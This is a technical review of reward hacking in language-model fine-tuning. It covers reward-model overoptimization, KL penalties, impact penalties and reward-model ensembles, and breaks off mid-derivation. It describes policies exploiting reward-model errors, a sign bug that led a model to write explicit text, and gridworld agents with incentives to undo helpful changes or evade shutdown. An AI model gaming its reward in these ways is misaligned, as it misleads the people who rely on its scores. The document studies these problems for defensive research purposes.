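# Reward-model ensembles and KL penalties as limits on reward exploitation in language-model fine-tuning

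## How fine-tuning on a learned reward goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its responses. Because nobody has a formula for a good response, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict these judgements, then train the language model to score well with the reward model. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of several stages of "post-training", alongside imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

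The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes. Its score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a language model trained against it for long enough can learn to produce responses that score well because of those mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Reward-model ensembles and KL penalties are two common ways to limit reward hacking, and they act at different points in training.

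### From human comparisons to a reward model

The best-known version of the process produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts. This supervised fine-tuning gives a model that follows instructions fairly well. Reinforcement learning then starts from that model, and a frozen copy is kept for comparison. Researchers call a language model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, so the frozen copy is the *reference policy*.

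Next the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. To get from pairs to a numerical score, Ouyang and colleagues used the standard Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

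$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of $-\log P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The loss is near zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and large when it scores far below. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it.

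Contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the reward models came close to that. They predicted the choices of the contractors whose rankings they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 70%. But these figures were measured on responses like those the contractors had compared, most of which came from supervised models.

### Optimizing against the reward model

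From here on, the reward model's score, called the *proxy reward*, stands in for people's judgments. The *true reward*, which nobody observes in full, is how well a response matches what people want.

Ouyang and colleagues optimized the proxy reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses that scored better than expected. PPO keeps each update small so that the policy stays close to its recent version, and repeats the cycle many times. The prompts need no human labels, and Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 of them.

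Best-of-n is much simpler and doesn't train the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This still amounts to a new policy, because it returns high-scoring responses more often than the reference policy does.

Either way, one would like to know how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

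$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$, where the ratio is how many times likelier a response is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

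*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example with only two possible responses, one good and one bad, each with probability ½ under the reference policy. Best-of-2 returns the bad response only when both draws are bad, so its probability falls to ¼ and that of the good response rises to ¾. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then ¾ log(3/2) + ¼ log(1/2), or about 0.13 nats. As n grows, the good response becomes nearly certain and the divergence approaches its upper limit of log 2, about 0.69 nats.

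Real language models have so many possible responses that the same long answer rarely turns up twice, and there a general formula is available. Let $u$ be the share of reference responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n returns that response $nu^{n-1}$ times as often as the reference policy does, because any of the n draws could be the one and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns gives

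$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave this expression in a footnote, and later papers treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In the two-response example at n = 10, it gives 1.40 nats, about twice the true value. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, so it is small when every response is very improbable. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved the bound another way and showed that it is exact when each response has its own reward and rewards vary continuously.

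In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the logarithm of n, the number of samples. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. One more nat would have taken nearly three times as many samples.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing each one harder than the last against the same reward model, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, although the reward model predicted otherwise. For the most heavily optimized policies, its predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices. Those policies wrote long, poor summaries full of quirks, though they still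 conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

Each point on such a curve requires new human judgements. The foundational quantitative study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), avoided this by replacing human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, whose score was treated as the true reward, or *gold reward*. The researchers used this gold model to label the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and measured the gold reward throughout. Nearly all their PPO runs had no KL penalty, because in their setup adding one widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

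The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. The stage past the peak is *overoptimization*.

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold reward in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With the initial policy's reward set to zero, and $a$ and $b$ as constants fitted separately for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

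The square root has a theoretical basis. Mroueh showed that if rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy can gain more than a fixed multiple of $d$, whatever algorithm is used. The term $a\,d$ therefore has the same form as this upper bound, and the term in $b$ is the reward lost to the proxy's errors.

Setting the derivative to zero locates the peaks. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so

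$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so

$$d = e^{\,a/b-1}, \qquad R = b\,e^{\,a/b-1}$$

The two curves come down at different speeds. Best-of-n is back at zero, no better than where it started, at twice the peak's distance, which is four times its KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve gets there at *e* times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. (Its formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very near the start, as the paper acknowledges.)

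The best-of-n formula has been tested beyond the data used to choose it. The team chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fitted when they ran n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

Larger reward models do better. For best-of-n, both constants change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fits all sizes, and the whole benefit of a larger proxy appears as a smaller $b$. If $b$ halves while $a$ stays fixed, the best-of-n peak is twice as far out and twice as high. The reinforcement-learning peak moves out much farther, because its position depends exponentially on $a/b$.

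Policy size, by contrast, made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

More comparisons also help, but in the 2022 study proxies of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Above that, more data meant higher gold reward and less overoptimization, though the study found no clean law for the relationship. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, peak gold reward grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy this fits hardly better than a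 plain logarithm (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns diminish very fast. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. In the paper's theory, the KL divergence that a policy can usefully reach grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going further risks overoptimization. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy.

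### Why a nat of PPO is not a nat of best-of-n

KL divergence works well enough as a measure of the amount of optimization within one algorithm, but not for comparing algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to go past it. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that, at equal average proxy reward, people judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be about equally good, although PPO had moved farther from the supervised model. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, best-of-n stops at 8.4 nats while some PPO runs pass 150, but part of that difference comes from how they calculated the two numbers.

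KL divergence counts every change in the policy, whether or not it has anything to do with reward. A policy that starts using a harmless new phrase moves away from the reference policy without any change in reward. A small, targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats of divergence. In best-of-n sampling, all the divergence comes from selecting outputs by proxy reward, whereas PPO also changes the policy in ways unrelated to that reward.

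The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still starts with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward, but it later reaches a higher peak gold reward.

### Where the errors come from

Part of the trouble is plain selection. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy reward $\hat{x}$, the average gold reward is then

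$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var(gold)}}{\mathrm{Var(gold)}+\mathrm{Var(noise)}}$$

Picking the highest-scoring response out of many partly selects for responses that the reward model overestimates. If the noise in the model's scores has half the variance of the gold reward, a third of any apparent gain is illusory.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They used a very small proxy reward model to pick the highest-scoring response from samples of different sizes. Among 10 responses, it was "A sponge", the correct answer, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with rewards of 0.90 and −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.55. A single riddle is noisy evidence, and the averages over many prompts are much smoother. The gold model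 also scores the pothole definition above the sponge. Gold reward is a stand-in for human judgement and has errors of its own, which this method cannot detect.

However, selection on independent noise can't explain why gold reward falls. The fraction above is always positive, so gold reward would keep rising with proxy reward, only by a smaller amount. Gold reward can fall only if the errors get worse as optimization proceeds.

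Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to optimization moving the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training comparisons, where what the reward model learned may no longer hold. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the policy can then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where that helps. They had seen policies do this in other experiments. They interpret the constant $b$ as mostly reflecting the effect of this shift in responses, and the smaller $b$ of larger reward models as reflecting greater robustness. They base this interpretation on the curves and did not measure the effect separately.

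The errors that lead to such failures are easy to find in a reward model before any optimization starts. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher in fewer than two-thirds of cases, while human evaluators chose it in about three-quarters. The same model scored a post's title higher when it was repeated than when it appeared once in about 42% of cases. These errors do little harm on ordinary summaries, but training can push a policy toward outputs that exploit them.

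Not every error in the proxy makes true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all responses correctly and does no damage. It also cites theoretical work in which true reward, depending on the conditions, improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimization moves towards.

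In practice, the proxy score often rises while the gold score falls, and newer training methods have similar problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same degradation in direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward comes from a written list of criteria, the gold score in a medical experiment peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

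Two remedies each address one half of this problem, the score or the policy. With a reward-model ensemble, developers train several reward models and lower the reward for responses on which the models disagree, taking disagreement as a sign that the score is unreliable. A KL penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\beta$ (the KL coefficient) from the training objective for every nat of the policy's divergence from the reference policy, whatever the reward model's score.

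## How the KL penalty works

With a KL penalty, training no longer maximizes the proxy reward alone. For each prompt $x$ it maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the policy's expected proxy reward, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, a policy 10 nats away needs an expected proxy reward at least one unit higher than the reference policy's to match its value on the full objective. At β = 0 there is no penalty. As β grows, the best policy approaches the reference policy.

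In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this objective to a reward model trained on human comparisons. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The penalty came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 with rewards drawn from music theory and in 2019 for dialogue. It doesn't require a learned reward. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that how tightly to constrain the policy is also a question when a program checks the answers.

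### Charging for each token

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The log-ratio for the response is therefore a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

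Here $y_{<t}$ is the text written before token $t$. The usual implementation subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward at every token and adds the reward model's score only at the end of the response. If the policy writes a token to which it gives probability 0.6 and the reference policy gives 0.3, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β. If the two probabilities are swapped, the penalty is −0.69β, which adds to the reward. The penalty can be negative for individual tokens, but its average over the policy's own responses is never negative.

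Developers can estimate the penalty just by sampling responses from the policy and looking up their probabilities under both models. Lambert calls this the reverse KL divergence. In this direction, the penalty is large when the policy often writes what the reference policy almost never writes, but small when it drops what the reference policy often writes. If the reference policy gives some response 30% of the time, a policy that never gives it receives a penalty of only 0.36 nats (−log 0.7), provided that the other responses keep their proportions. Giving a one-in-a-thousand response every time raises the penalty to 6.9 nats. If the policy ever gives a response with a reference probability of exactly zero, the penalty is infinite, so no finite reward can offset it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models rarely give a token zero probability, although the probability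 of a whole response can still be extremely small.

Gao and colleagues observe that PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows drift from the initial policy, even when the explicit KL penalty is zero.

### Choosing β and holding a target

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. If developers double every reward and double β, the best policy stays the same. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. They then used β = 0.1 for news summaries, so a gain of one standard deviation in reward offsets the penalty for 10 nats of KL divergence, and β = 0.03 for Reddit summaries, where the same gain offsets the penalty for about 33 nats.

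Even on a fixed scale, training runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

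When the policy's KL divergence is 10% above the target, the penalty coefficient β rises by 1%. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so β takes at least about 35 steps to double. The target was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing.

A slow controller can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run on a small model (125 million parameters) in which the controller adjusted β from a starting value of 0.05. The policy moved far from its starting point, the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward, and the reward began to fall halfway through training. The result comes from one random seed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

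### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one average and write the reward as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that its values don't add up to 1. Call their sum $Z$, and divide by it:

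$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and it achieves $\beta\log Z$.

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one response scores β higher than another, its odds relative to the other go up by a factor of about 2.7.

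Direct preference optimization rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the two policies' probabilities, so it also has a β. Developers normally keep this β fixed. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) choose a separate β for each pair of responses by checking how the preference implied by the policy changes when they raise or lower β slightly. They report better results on chatbot benchmarks than with other ways of loosening the penalty.

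Real training only approximates $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap using a known sentiment classifier as the reward. They sampled many continuations from the reference policy and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. After 2 million training samples, PPO's reward was well below this maximum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

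The penalty also splits into two parts that do different jobs:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher the more varied its responses are. The second part rewards text that is probable under the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues tried the sentiment task with no penalty and got strings of repeated cheerful words. With only an entropy bonus they still got gibberish, so the second part keeps the text readable. In the style tasks, they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance.

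### The Bayesian reading

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the highest-scoring response, or chooses among the highest-scoring responses if there is a tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would be a problem even with a perfect reward. People would not want a language model that answers every request for a poem with the same poem.

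With the penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. We can make this exact by subtracting a constant from all the rewards so that none is above zero, which leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a response is acceptable. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, the best policy is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training with the penalty amounts to variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too complicated to compute.

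A Bradley-Terry reward model puts the odds that a person prefers one response to another at *e* to the power of the difference in reward, which gives a measure of how strong this evidence is. At β = 1, the fine-tuned model's odds of producing the first response rather than the second are the original model's odds multiplied by these preference odds. At β = 0.1, the preference odds are raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each given the same verdict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes training with no penalty as an infinite update, equivalent to taking the reward as absolute truth.

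Under the Bayesian reading, fine-tuning can fail because the target $\pi^*$ is wrong or because training doesn't reach it. Much reward hacking comes from a wrong target, and in those cases a better optimizer makes the problem worse by bringing the policy closer to $\pi^*$.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while other methods that fit a policy to a target distribution work well, so the fitting must explain why training with the penalty works. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) later showed that RLHF is a special case of such distribution matching. The mathematics is sound, but the premise that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty is about where training ends up if it runs for long enough. In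 Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a penalty, gold reward still rose for a long time before it fell.

Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help with choosing β. Hubinger and colleagues add that fine-tuned models often settle on a narrow range of answers, which the posterior should not do. (One can also derive the penalty without Bayes, as protection against an adversary who may alter the reward.)

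### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses. A is passable, B is better, and C exploits an error in the reward model.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 6 | −2 |

The reference policy's expected true reward is 0.099 − 0.002 = 0.097. At β = 1, the formula multiplies B's probability by *e* and C's by $e^6$, or about 403. The three weights become 0.900, 0.269 and 0.403, with a sum of 1.573. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.572, 0.171 and 0.257. The policy now gives the exploit a quarter of the time, and its expected true reward is 0.171 − 2 × 0.257, or about −0.34. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

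$$0.572\log\frac{0.572}{0.900}+0.171\log\frac{0.171}{0.099}+0.257\log\frac{0.257}{0.001}\approx-0.259+0.094+1.423=1.258\text{ nats}$$

C accounts for more than the whole total, because the term for A is negative. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.097 |
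| 4 | 0.872 | 0.123 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.149 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.175 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.831 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.262 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.171 | 0.257 | 1.258 | 1.710 | −0.342 |

The table shows a small example of overoptimization. As β falls, the proxy reward rises in every row, while the true reward peaks at about 0.119 (near β = 2.6) and then drops. Below a β of about 1.7, the fine-tuned policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from.

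No choice of β does much better than that, because the penalty suppresses the exploit, C, only by also holding back the better answer, B. C's proxy reward is six times B's, so when B's odds against A grow by some factor, C's grow by the sixth power of that factor. A β that doubles B's odds raises C's 64-fold, and the expected true reward falls to 0.060.

Correcting the reward works much better here than tuning β. If the reward model gave C its true reward of −2, the policy at β = 1 would have an expected true reward of 0.230. That is 0.133 above the reference policy, about six times the largest gain available from tuning β. A cruder correction is to bound the reward, which Hubinger and colleagues recommend because a bound limits how far the update can go. Capping the proxy reward at 2 gives an expected true reward of 0.216 at β = 1. This cap works so well because the good answer happens to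 score below it, which a developer could not count on.

The penalized objective does not favor eliminating C, however long training runs. At β = 1, the best policy scores 0.453 on this objective, while the best policy that never gives C scores only 0.156. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that, near the optimum of a penalized objective, making bad outputs rarer requires giving up some of the return.

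Real prompts have far more than three possible responses, but A, B and C can also stand for kinds of response. If all responses of a kind have the same proxy reward, the best policy changes the total probability of each kind but keeps the proportions within it, so the arithmetic is the same. The example has only one exploit with one fixed score, so it leaves out how errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) deals with heavy-tailed errors, against which a KL penalty can fail altogether.

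### The penalty as an impact penalty

Before anyone applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, AI safety researchers were using a formula of the same form to limit side effects. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't account for vases. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts an impact penalty from the task reward. The penalty has a baseline state of the world, a measure of how far the current state deviates from it, and a coefficient that sets the penalty's weight. The coefficient should be high enough that the robot won't break a vase to save a little time, but low enough that it will still make the changes its task requires.

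The KL penalty has the same three parts:

| Penalty | Baseline | Measure of deviation |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | What the reference policy would write | KL divergence between the two policies |
| Relative reachability | The world if the agent had done nothing at this step | Average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states |
| Attainable utility preservation | The same | Change in how well the agent could pursue other goals |

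A poorly chosen baseline can give an agent a reason to behave badly. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds (small grids of squares on which a simulated agent moves), a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi away, because the person can't undo eating it. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it falls. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the vase would be broken, so the agent has a reason to put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step.

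At each token, the KL penalty compares the policy's choice with what the reference policy would write after the same text, including anything unusual the policy has already written. Once the policy has been penalized for an odd opening, the penalty therefore gives it no incentive to undo that opening. The rest of the response may add almost no further penalty if the reference policy would have continued the same way.

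*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent a set of additional reward functions and penalizes any change in how well it could pursue them. It penalizes gains as well as losses because an agent that evades shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The additional rewards can be random, and in one of the paper's gridworlds five were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues say that the penalty's weight loosely reflects how badly specified the designers think the reward is. β, the weight on the KL penalty, can be interpreted the same way. Above a certain penalty weight, the agents in these gridworlds never finished their task, and a language model with a very large β likewise stays at the reference policy.

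The comparison follows from the formulas, but these papers don't make it. Both papers on side effects appeared before Ziegler and colleagues' work. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, discuss KL regularization and list impact regularization among other approaches to reward hacking, but don't relate the two. The forum post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* comes closer by likening impact measures to regularizers in machine learning, such as a penalty on large parameter values, and noting that people often interpret such a penalty as a prior. Korbak and colleagues also interpret the reference policy as a prior, but they base this on Bayesian inference rather than on side effects.

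Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure change in the world, or in what the agent can do in it, whereas the KL penalty measures change in the distribution of text. Suppose a program asks a language model whether to delete a folder, and the reference policy answers "yes" half the time. A policy that always answers "yes" has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy, whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of somebody's thesis.

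Laidlaw and colleagues show how much this can matter when actions have lasting effects. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the reference policy at every step, giving only slightly less insulin each time, and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty gave −599. A KL penalty on actions, at its best setting, gave −73.4, no improvement on the reference policy. Penalizing the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies' distributions of states and actions instead raised the true reward to −48.9.

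For a chatbot that writes a single response to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because nothing happens between the prompt and the response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ when developers train language models over many turns of conversation or with tools.

### What the penalty does not depend on

The KL divergence depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so it can't reflect whether the proxy reward is accurate for a new kind of response. If C in the three-response example were an excellent answer, with a true reward of 6, every probability in the table would be the same, and the penalty at β = 3 would still keep C's probability down to 0.7%.

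A bug at OpenAI showed by accident that the KL penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward is the opposite of what was intended. Ziegler and colleagues report that the bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

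The KL penalty discourages departures from the reference policy whether or not that policy behaves well. If the reward model scores a true statement and a false one equally, the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy, whatever the penalty weight β. The fine-tuned model therefore keeps any fault of the reference policy that the reward model fails to detect.

Even when the reward model detects a fault, the policy incurs a KL penalty if correcting it means moving away from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments used GPT-2, without any supervised training on summaries, as the reference policy. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of its summaries of news articles, and only 6 in each set made no unsupported statements. After fine-tuning, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made none,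 mostly because the model copied whole sentences from the source.

Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, copying both made the summaries more truthful and exploited a weakness in the judgements behind the reward. The size of the KL penalty did not depend on which of these effects copying had.

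## How reward-model ensembles are built and combined

An ensemble changes the reward itself, unlike the KL penalty. Several reward models (the ensemble's members) score each response, and a rule combines their scores into one. The scores should be similar when the training comparisons are enough to determine how good a response is, but they may differ widely when the models have to extrapolate.

The idea predates its use with language models. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without considering lava. The training environment contains no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava would have led to the same behaviour there as the one she wrote, and both are equally plausible accounts of what she wanted. The robot therefore samples many plausible reward functions and takes the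 route that does best under the worst of them. Because the samples disagree about lava, the robot avoids it. It would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Training the members

The simplest method is to train the same reward model several times on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues usually trained five. The seed determined only the order of the training data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. Each model was trained on all the data, because a reward model trained on less predicts preferences less well. A single carefully tested model could not have replaced the ensemble, because low validation loss did not guarantee that a model would avoid overoptimization. Among their 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses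 did.

Another method trains each member on different data. Gleave and Irving (2022) used bagging in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, training each member on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. A sample as large as the original dataset leaves out about 37% of the comparisons and repeats others. This makes the members differ more, but each trains on fewer distinct comparisons.

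Both methods normally start every member from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, instead pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The random seed determined the initial parameters and the sample of text the model learned from. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Five reward models with different pretraining form a *pretrain ensemble*, and five that share one pretrained model form a *finetune ensemble*. Pretrain ensembles are more varied but take far more compute to build.

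### Members as samples from a posterior

In Bayesian terms, the comparisons leave many reward functions possible, some more probable than others. Starting from a prior $P(r)$, the posterior after seeing a dataset $D$ of comparisons is

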